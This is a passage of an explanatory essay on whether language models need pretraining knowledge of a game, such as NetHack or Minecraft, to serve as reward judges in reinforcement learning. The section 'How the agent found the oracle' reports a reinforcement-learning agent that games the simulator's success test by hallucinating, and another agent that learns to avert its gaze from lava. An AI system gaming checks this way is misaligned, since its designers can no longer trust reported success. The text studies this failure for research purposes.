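# Does a language model need to know an environment from pretraining before it can judge reward in it?

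## How a language model's judgements become a reward, and what familiarity means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Usually the designer of the task writes the rule that produces this number. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models to produce it. The model reads an account of what the program has just done and assesses it, and software turns the assessment into a reward. The best-known successes come from games such as NetHack and Minecraft, about which players have written a great deal online. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, so its judgements of these games may rest on what players wrote about them. Researchers still disagree about how far they do, and about whether a model could judge as well in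 a setting that nobody has described.

The program that learns is the agent, and the environment is whatever it acts in: a game, a simulated robot arm, a website. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action by a rule known as its policy, and the environment returns the next observation. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The agent's aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. The value function is that expected sum, counted from a given state onwards:

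$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent starts from, $\pi$ is its policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the ways the attempt might go.

Reward and value often differ. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal square. The environment gives +1 at the goal and nothing before it. Picking up the key therefore earns no reward, but it raises the value of the agent's position, because the agent cannot pass the door without it. An agent that begins with random moves gets no signal that the key is useful, and may wander for a long time before it reaches its first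 reward. Reward is called sparse when almost every step gives zero, and it can be very sparse in large environments. One standard NetHack task gives 50 points when the agent finds a character called the oracle, more than five levels down a dungeon full of monsters, and nothing until then.

A designer can add smaller rewards along the way by hand, but this is laborious and easy to get wrong. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) observe in *Motif* that a person facing a locked door needs no such help, since everyone knows what keys are for. Language models have absorbed a great deal of this kind of knowledge from the internet, so a designer could ask a model instead of writing the rewards by hand.

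The designer hopes the model will give credit for the key. A model that recognised only the finished goal would reproduce the sparse reward that caused the problem. To give credit earlier, the model has to predict what leads to what in this particular environment, so its prior knowledge or ignorance of that environment can affect the reward.

### Four routes from judgement to reward

The language model whose assessments become reward is the judge. In their 2024 comparison Klissarov and colleagues distinguish four ways of using one.

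The judge can compare two observations and pick the one that shows more progress towards a goal, or neither. A separate, much smaller network then learns a reward, called a preference reward, from many such choices.

A language model can also give a number directly. In the 2024 comparison, the model is prompted to rate progress from 0 to 5, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The software doesn't have to query the model at every step. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that rarely receive a reward, the software turns each new state into a prompt, stores the model's answer, and reuses it whenever the same prompt recurs.

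The model can also write a program that computes the reward. In Eureka, a system that Murphy describes, the language model proposes a batch of reward functions in Python, reinforcement learning trains an agent on each, and the model uses the resulting scores to write a better batch. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the model revises its program up to three times using diagnostics from short trial runs. In both, the code rather than the model assesses what the agent does. The prompt also normally includes a good deal of information about the environment, such as the simulator's source code in Eureka or a description in the 2026 paper, so success with this method is weak evidence about what the model remembered from pretraining.

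The remaining route computes the reward from embeddings instead of a written answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to encode the content of a text or an image. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current observation and a written goal, which is higher when the two point in more similar directions. For example, the Minecraft reward model MineCLIP, trained on a large corpus of videos paired with text, scores how well the last few frames of play match an instruction such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool.

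These routes draw on different kinds of knowledge. Similarity requires only that the goal look like its description. Klissarov and colleagues argue in the Motif paper that similarity, reward code and scores for whole trajectories can specify a task but cannot supply foresight about how to complete it. They were proposing a rival method, and their claim seems too strong for numerical scores in general, since a prompt can ask for a score based on progress just as it can ask for a preference based on progress. Still, the preference route performed best overall in the 2024 comparison, and much of the evidence about familiarity concerns it.

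A reward model fitted to preferences is also the most common source of reward when reinforcement learning is used to train language models themselves, according to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The judge can read a chatbot's answer for itself, but the meaning of an event in a game depends on the game's rules.

### Preference reward, step by step

Motif is the clearest example. Its environment is NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in keyboard characters. The player explores levels, fights monsters and collects useful objects.

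Turning a language model's judgements into a reward first requires a set of observations. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from an existing agent while it trained for a billion steps on NetHack's own score. They saved 100 attempts at every 100 million steps and repeated this with ten random seeds, which gave about ten million observations from both clumsy and competent play. They did not record actions or rewards. On 10 to 20% of its screens, NetHack prints a short message, such as "The door opens." These messages serve as captions, the short texts that the judge reads instead of the raw observation, so it never sees the map.

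To label the data, the software draws half a million pairs of observations and gives each pair's captions to the judge, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The prompt instructs the model to describe NetHack and the aim of the game from its own knowledge, then analyse both captions and give a verdict of 1, 2 or none. If the software finds no verdict in the answer, it prompts the model once more, and it drops the pair if that fails too. Pairs with identical captions automatically get "none". The order of the prompt matters for the question of familiarity because the judge sets out its knowledge of the game before it judges anything.

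In one published example, the judge compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first because the stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet might help in a fight. Klissarov and colleagues present this as the judge using knowledge of the task to anticipate what could happen next. The choice is reasonable, but the argument for it is weak because a staircase up leads back towards the surface. A model can evidently know a great deal about NetHack and still misread its stock phrases. In another example, the judge took "It's solid stone" to describe the floor under the player's feet, although the game prints it when the player bumps into a wall.

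The third step turns verdicts into numbers. A small network assigns a reward $r_\phi(o)$ to each observation $o$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links these rewards to choices:

$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$. It is one half when the two rewards are equal. If the network gives a reward of 2 for opening a door and 0 for bumping into a wall, the probability that the judge prefers opening the door is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it.

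Training adjusts $\phi$ until these probabilities agree as well as possible with the verdicts. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. Write $p$ for $P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2]$, so that $1-p$ is the probability that the judge prefers $o_2$. The loss on a single pair is then:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } y = 1 \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if } y = 2 \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) & \text{if } y = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

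Here $y$ is the verdict, $\varnothing$ means "none", and logarithms are natural. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over all labelled pairs. If the judge chose the door in the example above, to which the network gave a probability of 0.88, the loss is $-\log 0.88$, about 0.13. If the judge had chosen the wall, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would move the two rewards towards each other and eventually reverse their order. For a verdict of "none", the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

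Motif changes this reward in two ways before the agent receives it. It sets any reward below a threshold to zero, which removes some of the noise from uncertain judgements. It also divides the reward for a message by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current attempt and $\beta$ is a constant that the later paper gives as 3. With that value, a message earns an eighth of its original reward the second time it appears, so the agent gains little by opening the same door repeatedly.

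Finally, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on a weighted sum of the judged reward and the environment's own reward. With the weight on the environment's reward set to zero, Motif's agent reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. This stage no longer involves the language model. The judged reward comes from a small network that reads NetHack messages character by character, and the language model's knowledge of the game, including any gaps, affects that network only through the labels.

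### The parts of familiarity

Familiarity is how much the judge learned in pretraining about an environment's rules, vocabulary and goals. The same game can therefore be familiar to one model and unknown to another. For example, FLAN-T5 XXL, an older language model that Klissarov and colleagues also questioned, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. *NovelGym* (2024), a test bed for agents in changing worlds, similarly defines novelty relative to an agent's knowledge and perception.

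Familiarity has several parts that can vary separately, so it is more than a single quantity that is high for NetHack and low for a private company's stock-control software. The formal theory of reinforcement learning gives a way to separate these parts. An environment has, among other things, a transition function (what happens after each action), a reward function, an observation function (what the agent perceives of the true state) and a distribution of starting states. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a collection of tasks as one environment with a variable setting that can alter any of these. Driving is one of its examples. A different road surface changes the transitions, a different destination changes the reward, nightfall changes the observations and another town changes the starting state.

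For a judge, the transition function corresponds to the rules. *NovGrid* (2022) is a grid world in which the way objects and actions work can change while the agent's mission stays the same. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives two examples. In one, only a yellow key opens the door at first, and later only a blue key does. In the other, lava that used to end the attempt becomes safe to walk on. Nothing on the screen shows that the rules have changed. A judge that has read about keys and lava in other games would have the vocabulary it needs but would still give credit for the wrong key.

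The goal can change while the rules of the environment stay the same. Klissarov and colleagues made three variants of Motif by changing only the part of the prompt that tells the model whether to prefer gold, descent or combat. With the combat prompt, the reward favoured attacks on the agent's own pet, which were among the least rewarded events under the default prompt. When a prompt doesn't state the goal, the model has to supply it from memory, so only some tests measure knowledge of goals.

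Vocabulary is the set of words and symbols an environment uses to report events. Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, marks each guessed letter black, yellow or green. A judge that has not learned this code cannot tell a good guess from a poor one, even if it has learned English spelling well. The prompt can supply this knowledge too. The Wordle prompts in the 2024 comparison explain all three colours, so a good result with them does not show that the judge learned the code in pretraining.

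The form of the observations also matters, because a model may know about an environment and still misread what it is shown. *RoboReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of robot tasks, finds that vision-language models (language models that also take images) are far worse at rewarding robots than at judging images or text, even though the tasks involve familiar objects such as drawers. Models can also misread plain text. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses a bare grid called Darkroom, where the judge compares two lists of positions to see which trajectory spent more time at the goal. Several small open models from the Qwen2.5 family did poorly, mainly because they miscounted. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 pairs correctly, and its sample response includes a snippet of Python code to help with the task. Darkroom's rules fit in a sentence and the prompt supplied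 the goal, so missing knowledge does not explain the errors. Poor judgement in an obscure environment is therefore weak evidence of unfamiliarity until someone has ruled out problems with counting or vision.

### New maps and new rules

Many environments in this field are procedurally generated, meaning a program builds a new level from a random seed for each attempt. In Procgen, a widely used suite of such games, researchers commonly train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range of levels. NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, and Crafter, a small survival game similar to Minecraft, builds a new landscape.

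A new dungeon is not always unfamiliar to a judge. It has layout novelty, meaning that the rooms, monsters and objects are in new places but the rules stay the same. Rule novelty means that the rules, the meaning of symbols or the consequences of actions differ from what the judge has read. NovelGym lists changes to the layout of the grid separately from changes to the recipes by which objects turn into other objects. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the example of house rules, where a group of friends plays a well-known card game in its own slightly different way. People who know the original cope without much difficulty, but even a small rule change can be catastrophic for a trained reinforcement-learning agent. A large part of what the experiments have to settle is whether a language model acting as judge handles rule changes more like those people or more like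 the agent.

A new layout makes the task harder for the agent, which has to find its way, but it may hardly affect the judge. "You descend the stairs" means the same thing in every NetHack dungeon, and a twenty-year-old player's guide still applies to newly generated levels. In Motif, the judge reads only the game's messages, not the map. A judge that works from images might be affected more by unusual layouts, though it too would be applying rules it could have read about.

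NetHack's rules are fixed and heavily documented, and the judge's answers give indirect evidence of that documentation. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 what it knew about the game, it described permanent death, side quests and the Amulet of Yendor, which the player must fetch from the bottom of the dungeon. Llama 2 had not been fine-tuned on NetHack, so it must have learned this from general training text. Crafter's rules are also fixed. So procedural generation alone does not make an environment unfamiliar to a judge, and success on newly generated levels does not prove that a model can judge reward in an environment it never encountered in pretraining.

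The effect of a change on a judge depends on whether the judge's verdict relies on the thing that changed, and the size of the change is a poor guide to this. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) arranges changes in eight levels, from the properties of a single object up to features of the whole environment. That ordering suits an agent that has to revise its picture of the world, but a change at the lowest level, such as which key fits the door, can reverse a judge's verdict. Whether a change is cosmetic is also a poor guide. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) gives an example in which one colour on the Monopoly board is replaced with another, and a player could carry on as before. In Wordle, however, a new colour code changes what every coloured letter means.

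There are three views on how much a language model's familiarity with an environment matters. The first is that the model's reward judgements draw on text about that particular environment, so a model that was not trained on such text will give poor guidance. The second is that a general understanding of language and of how the world works is enough to recognise progress, even in an environment that nobody has written about. The third is that a model may well lack knowledge it needs, but designers can supply it through a few lines in the prompt, a manual or further training.

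## The view that the reward comes from what was written about the game

According to the first view, a language model can judge NetHack because it learned from decades of players' explanations of the game. Motif is the best evidence for this. Its agent made progress on tasks where earlier methods had failed, and the judge saw only the name of the game, a sentence of advice and some very short messages. Anything else it knew about newts or dungeon levels had to come from pretraining.

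### What Motif achieved in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on five tasks. In the score task, the environment's reward is the NetHack score. The three staircase tasks give 50 points when the agent first enters the second, third and fourth level of the dungeon respectively, and nothing before that. The fifth is the oracle task. For comparison, they trained some agents on the environment's reward alone and others on that reward plus a bonus from random network distillation. This standard method rewards an agent for reaching observations unlike those it has seen before. Neither kind of comparison agent has any prior knowledge of the game.

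On the score task, training on the judged reward alone produced higher scores than training on the score itself, and combining the two rewards did better still. On the easiest staircase task, Motif learned faster than the others, but the agent with the novelty bonus ended with a higher success rate. On the third and fourth levels, both comparison agents stayed at zero, while Motif made clear progress even without the environment's reward. On the oracle task, Motif reached a success rate of about 30% with the combined reward. No earlier method had made real progress on that task without human demonstrations.

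The first view predicts roughly this pattern. An agent can find the first staircase by wandering, so advice from someone who knows the game does little more than save time. Further down, random play almost never reaches the reward, so an agent needs to be told which early events are promising.

The agents also played differently. The one trained on the score rushed down the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, before it was strong enough to fight them. The Motif agent, trained only on the judged reward, killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer, which is closer to how people play. NetHack gives the player a pet at the start, and killing it earns points. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4% of the time and the Motif agent 33.4%, though the Motif agent's figure varied a good deal between runs. A language model doesn't need to have read about NetHack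 to object to killing a pet, so this difference fits the second view at least as well as the first.

Two further checks suggest that the judge's verdicts mattered. When Klissarov and colleagues replaced the verdicts with a reward of 1 for every message, the method was no longer competitive. When they kept only the data from weaker attempts, which scored below 700, performance hardly fell. It collapsed only when they cut the dataset to a few tens of thousands of pairs. So the reward did not depend on examples of skilled play, and its standard for good play seems to have come from the language model.

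However, training failed without the correction for repeated messages. The judge favoured messages about armour and weapons, since picking up and using equipment is a standard way to grow stronger in NetHack. But the research version of the score task leaves out the actions needed to use these objects, so the agent got stuck in endless loops pursuing them. The judge's preference made sense for NetHack as players describe it, but not for this version. In this small, unplanned case, what the judge had read about the game misled the agent, and the correction hid the problem.

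### Whether the judge used knowledge of NetHack

A good result in a famous game doesn't show that the game's fame caused it. Three of Motif's experiments test this more directly, because they vary the judge's knowledge or the information in the prompt.

One sentence in Motif's usual prompt tells the judge to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Klissarov and colleagues removed this sentence and called the result a zero-knowledge prompt. The judge then had to work out for itself what a player should be trying to do. An agent trained only on the resulting reward still performed well on the score task. The new prompt left out advice about good play, but it still named NetHack and told the model to recall the game's goal. This encouraged the model to use whatever it had read about the game, so the result supports the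 first view. Removing the name as well would have tested the second view.

Putting the sentence back raised performance significantly, so the judge's own knowledge was enough for a useful reward, but a short hint still helped. Hints also made a difference in the variants of Motif that favour gold, combat or descent. Compared with the zero-knowledge prompt, the gold variant led to 106% more gold and the combat variant to 150% more kills, though the descent variant increased descents by only 17%. Llama 2 evidently had plenty of knowledge about NetHack, but the zero-knowledge prompt didn't specify which of the game's many possible aims the designers cared about.

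The size of the judge also mattered. Klissarov and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its capacity). Larger judges led to higher success rates on the task of reaching the third level, and the 70-billion-parameter judge led to success much more consistently than the other two on the oracle task. Larger models usually retain more of their training text, including obscure facts about games. They also follow instructions better and draw better inferences from a short message, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these abilities made the difference.

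Klissarov and colleagues asked FLAN-T5 a single question about NetHack, and its answer misidentified the game as a first-person shooter. They never used the model as the judge, so its ignorance of the game doesn't show that a reward built from its choices would have failed. Even this model could conceivably have ranked "You kill the newt!" above "You collapse under your load."

The messages that the trained reward ranks highest are mixed evidence for this view. Near the top are "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs." and "You find a hidden passage.", which anyone with a general idea of dungeons would welcome. Another is "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol." Someone new to the game would probably take this as a threat, but in NetHack it means that the level has a vault, and vaults usually hold gold. If the judge preferred the message for that reason, it was using knowledge specific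 to the game. However, "It's a wall." also ranks near the top, although it doesn't describe progress. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages, which could explain the guard message's high rank without any knowledge of vaults.

### How the agent found the oracle

Motif's 30% success rate on the oracle task is misleading. Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level, while the real oracle is more than five levels down.

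The agent had learned to survive, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters in false and changing forms. The agent then stopped fighting and stayed close to a monster, even if the monster attacked. If the agent lived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle. The simulator checks whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle, so it counted the task as done.

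Agents trained on the environment's reward alone never discovered this. Klissarov and colleagues call it misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour on their own can produce unwanted behaviour when added together. The agent learned to fight and stay alive from the judged reward, and the 50 points gave it a reason to use those skills to hallucinate.

They then closed the loophole by requiring that the agent not be hallucinating when it meets the oracle. Motif still solved this version with the combined reward, but less often. With the judged reward alone, it did only slightly better than the comparison agents. This second experiment is the fairer measure of whether Motif can guide an agent to the oracle. The wording of the prompt also affected the result. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon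 and looked for the oracle as intended, but the same rewording made no significant difference on the score task.

The lesson for the first view is that a judge can know a game well and still contribute to a reward that an agent exploits. The judge had labelled its pairs of messages before this training began, from a prompt that didn't mention the oracle task. The weak point was in the success test of the simulator, which is research software that players' guides are unlikely to describe. The same was true of the missing actions for armour and weapons. In both cases the environment differed slightly from the game that people had written about, and knowing the game didn't protect against the problem.

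### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a large, varied set of messages before the judge can start, and those messages came from an agent that was learning from the game's score. Using Motif on a task with sparse reward therefore assumes that a denser reward already exists, which is a practical weakness and also complicates the argument about knowledge.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) removed that requirement in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. While the agent trains, their system, ONI, sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine and builds the reward from the answers. The model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 successor to Llama 2. It can't keep up with the agent, which takes tens of thousands of steps per second. In two billion steps it labelled about 810,000 messages,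 no more than 0.04% of what the agent saw.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into reward. Retrieval, the simplest, stores the judge's label for each message, helpful or unhelpful, in a table. A helpful message earns 1 whenever it comes up again, and any message not yet in the table earns 0. Classification trains a small network to predict the same labels, so it can also reward messages that resemble labelled ones. Ranking uses Motif's pairwise comparisons of messages.

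Classification matched Motif on the score and both staircase tasks that Zheng and colleagues used (levels three and four), and came somewhat behind on the oracle task. Retrieval was often close to it. Ranking gave no significant gain over classification, even though it can score finding a rare artefact above finding two gold coins. When the software kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval got much worse and classification held up. These results suggest that NetHack's early levels need only a coarse reward. The agent keeps seeing the same few kinds of message, and it is enough to know that finding a hidden passage is good and bumping into things isn't. Zheng and colleagues point out that all their tasks take place at the start of the game, and they expect the richer designs to help more where messages vary more.

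In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also report a failure unrelated to the judge's knowledge. With the same judge and the same game, the agent failed to learn when they removed duplicate messages before drawing pairs for the ranking method. They suspect that the blank message, by far the most common one an agent sees, was responsible. After the change it was only one entry among about 70,000, so the network rarely learned its value. Anyone who gets a bad result with Motif in an obscure game would have to rule out this kind of fault before attributing the result to the judge's lack of knowledge.

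Another finding is harder to explain on the first view. Before building ONI, Zheng and colleagues reran Motif's code with Llama 3.1 judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the score and oracle tasks, they saw no significant difference between the two, whereas the gap between sizes of Llama 2 had been large. Someone who holds the first view can answer that a small model from 2024 may know as much about NetHack as a large one from 2023. That could well be true, but then Llama 2's improvement from 7 to 70 billion parameters is no longer good evidence that more knowledge keeps giving better reward. At most, there seems to be a threshold of knowledge, which an 8-billion-parameter model has already passed on these tasks.

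The other finding comes from a baseline with no language model acting as judge. It uses ready-made word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. The software adds up the vectors of the words in a message, does the same for a sentence that states the goal, and divides the cosine similarity of the two by a count of repeats, as Motif does with its reward:

$$r(o_t) = \frac{1}{N(c_t)^{3}} \cdot \frac{e(c_t)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c_t)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

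Here $c_t$ is the caption at step $t$, $g$ is the goal sentence, $e$ is the sum of the word vectors in a text, and $N(c_t)$ counts repeats. The method ignores word order, but it closely tracked or matched Motif and ONI on the four tasks. It failed completely without the division by $N(c_t)^3$, just as Motif failed without its own correction for repeats.

This baseline can relate "kill" to "killing" and probably "kobold" to "monster", but it has no information about what the Amulet of Yendor is for. If it does about as well as a judge pretrained on text about NetHack, then such pretraining can't be necessary for good performance on these tasks. The baseline does get some knowledge of the game from the goal sentence, which is Motif's advice about monsters, gold and stairs, written by a person who understood NetHack. That sentence appears to contain most of what an agent needs to know about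 the early game.

The word vectors failed to separate two opposite goals. Zheng and colleagues gave the baseline one goal to collect gold but never fight, and another to fight but never collect gold. The two sentences share many words, and the baseline produced two agents that behaved almost identically. ONI's retrieval method separated the goals. But the language model's advantage came from interpreting the word "never", together with a few labelled examples in the prompt that matched each goal. That is a general language skill and doesn't depend on NetHack in particular.

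ONI's judges had more help than Motif's. The prompt for retrieval and classification names the game, asks the model to recall what it knows, states the goal and works through four example messages with their correct labels. One example explains that the sound of someone counting money means gold is nearby. So ONI's success doesn't show how much the model would have known by itself. Motif's zero-knowledge prompt remains the best evidence that the model knew something useful, because the judge had to supply the goal from memory. The word-vector method could not start without a goal sentence.

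### Minecraft

The evidence from Minecraft is different because the reward model was deliberately trained on the game. For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft play, 33 years of footage in total. They trained the reward model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 clips from these videos, each 16 seconds long, to match each clip to what the player was saying at the time. They also gathered 6,735 pages of the Minecraft wiki and over 340,000 Reddit posts, but used neither for the reward.

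MineCLIP builds on CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images to text. Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with plain CLIP, which was not trained on the Minecraft videos, as a source of reward. They used eight tasks that the simulator can check, and the agent also received a reward for actual success. The table gives success rates in percent. One version of MineCLIP takes the order of the frames into account, and the other averages them.

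| Task | MineCLIP, ordered frames | MineCLIP, averaged frames | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Plain CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
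| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Plain CLIP scored zero on every task. On the spider task, an agent rewarded only for final success won 47.8% of the time, so using CLIP as the judge was worse than having no judge. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones that CLIP gave the agent misleading signals. If so, a judge unfamiliar with the environment can harm training rather than just fail to help.

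Familiarity explains only part of the results in the table. The averaging version of MineCLIP learned from the same videos and still scored 6.5% or less on all four animal tasks. To reward milking a cow, a model apparently needs to follow movement over time as well as recognise the cow. The effect of the videos is therefore clearest in the fights with spiders and zombies, where both versions of MineCLIP did well and plain CLIP scored zero. The figures are averages over only three training runs, and some vary widely between runs (the 64.5% for milking has a standard deviation of 37 points).

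Fan and colleagues also tested the judges directly, without any agent learning from them. For each of four more open-ended tasks, people picked out 100 successful and 100 failed attempts, and each model classified them. The models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of real successes a model identifies with the share of its claimed successes that are real. MineCLIP scored above 97 out of 100 on all four tasks. Plain CLIP scored 98.4 for finding an ocean and 80.6 for digging a hole, but only 54.1 for laying carpet and 48.7 for finding a Nether portal, a glowing gateway that exists only in Minecraft. A judge that called every attempt a success would have scored 66.7. Fan and colleagues attribute plain CLIP's two higher scores to the similar texture of oceans and holes in Minecraft and in real life.

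I think this is the best support for the first view outside NetHack, because one general model judged reward well where the game resembles the real world and badly where it doesn't.

However, only the game's appearance was unfamiliar, not its rules. MineCLIP also learned about Minecraft from material that researchers chose for that purpose, unlike a language model that happened to read about a game in pretraining. Its success shows that knowledge of a game can improve a judge, and that designers can add this knowledge after pretraining.

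Auto MC-Reward, published in 2024, uses a language model to write the reward as code. The model in this system, which Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Auto MC-Reward*, describe, never watches the game. Its prompt contains a description of the task, information about the game and the exact format of the observations, such as the distance to the nearest block of each type, the agent's health and its past positions. The code produces two signals, and the system fixes their size in advance:

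$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(s) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(d)$$

Here $s$ covers final success or a disaster such as death, $d$ covers progress along the way, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only whether a number is positive, negative or zero. The model therefore only has to decide whether something is good or bad, not how good or bad. A second language model reviews the code up to three times. After some training, a third model reads records of failed attempts and suggests changes.

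The search for diamonds shows why Li and colleagues' system needed the third model. The first reward encouraged the agent to move, so it shuffled back and forth. The system changed the code to favour places the agent had not visited. The agent also kept dying in lava, because the reward penalised lost health but had no specific penalty for lava. Once the system added one, the agent learned to look up or down to keep lava out of view, so a third revision limited the angle of its gaze. With this method, the agent obtained a diamond, starting from nothing, in 36.5% of attempts.

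A language model trained on the web has almost certainly read about lava, one of the best-known dangers in Minecraft, yet the first reward in Auto MC-Reward left it out. The improvement came from records of what the agent had done. The designers supplied the basic information about the game, and much of the rest came from the agent's failed attempts, so Auto MC-Reward is weak evidence for the view that the reward comes from what was written about the game.

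### The missing comparison

All these systems worked in games that people have written a great deal about, and none of the experiments removed that written record while keeping everything else the same. To show that the record matters, researchers would need to run the same method and judge in a comparable game that nobody has written about.

For Motif, that would mean a new game with NetHack's short messages and its long delay between a promising event and a reward. The game would have to be about as hard for the agent to learn as NetHack, since otherwise a lower score might be due to the game rather than the judge. Its designers would have to keep its rules out of the judge's training data. Crafter would be unsuitable because a judge could apply what it learned about Minecraft. Renaming the monsters would not be enough either, because "The door opens." would still mean the same thing. Some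 events would need consequences that a reader could not guess. The Wordle test with changed colours meets this last requirement on a very small scale.

Researchers could then give Llama 2 the zero-knowledge prompt in both games. If the first view is right, the reward should work in NetHack and fail in the new game. If the agent did about as well in both, the text about NetHack in Llama 2's pretraining data would have contributed little. Klissarov and colleagues seem to have expected some difficulty, since they suggest, as future work, fine-tuning a language model before applying Motif to a domain it doesn't know.

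## The view that general understanding is enough to judge

According to the second view, a judge needs only a readable description of what happened and the ordinary understanding that people bring to a game they have never played. A newcomer to NetHack would play badly, but could guess that "You find a hidden passage." is better news than "You collapse under your load." The word-vector baseline's good results in NetHack lend this view some support, as does the more general argument that evaluating is easier than acting.

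### Why judging may need less knowledge than acting

Klissarov and colleagues made this argument a guiding principle of Motif. A language model can judge a game from coarse descriptions of events, whereas playing it requires following each observation in detail and knowing what every action does. The judge doesn't need to know the controls, because the agent learns those by practice.

The same asymmetry appears in other fields. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give the example of prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) says that choosing between options is easier still, provided that one of them is right. Anyone who can check a single answer can also choose, by checking each option in turn, but the reverse doesn't hold. The task of Motif's judge falls between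 checking and choosing, because it compares two captions but neither has to show any progress.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers reward models that use a language model's own probabilities as the score. It proves that such a model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a very small chance can remain very small after training.

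Evaluating isn't always easier, though. *Answer Matching* points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one may be easier than deciding whether a borderline answer is correct. The same could be true in a game where most moves are acceptable. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses a contrary result from software testing, where language models were better at writing checks for a program than at recognising which checks were correct.

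The argument also doesn't show that a judge can do without relevant knowledge. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and judge other models' solutions, and the models that solved more problems were generally better judges. A judge's own ability made little difference on easy problems, and sometimes made little difference on very hard ones. NetHack's early messages may be easy to judge, since a table of helpful and unhelpful messages was often nearly enough to train the agent.

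Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the role of knowledge more directly in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease, then asked each model either to supply the name or to say whether a proposed name was correct. The models consistently learned to recognise the right name before they could supply it. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with real facts that have different amounts of text about them on the web: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Where there was too little text, the models could neither state the fact nor recognise it.

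So a judge may need to have read less about a rule than a player does, but it still needs to have read something about it. A model that has read nothing about NetHack cannot know that the sound of a patrolling guard means a vault is near. The second view therefore also depends on the claim that judging progress mostly requires facts that hold in many environments, such as that keys open doors.

### Judging and acting in four environments

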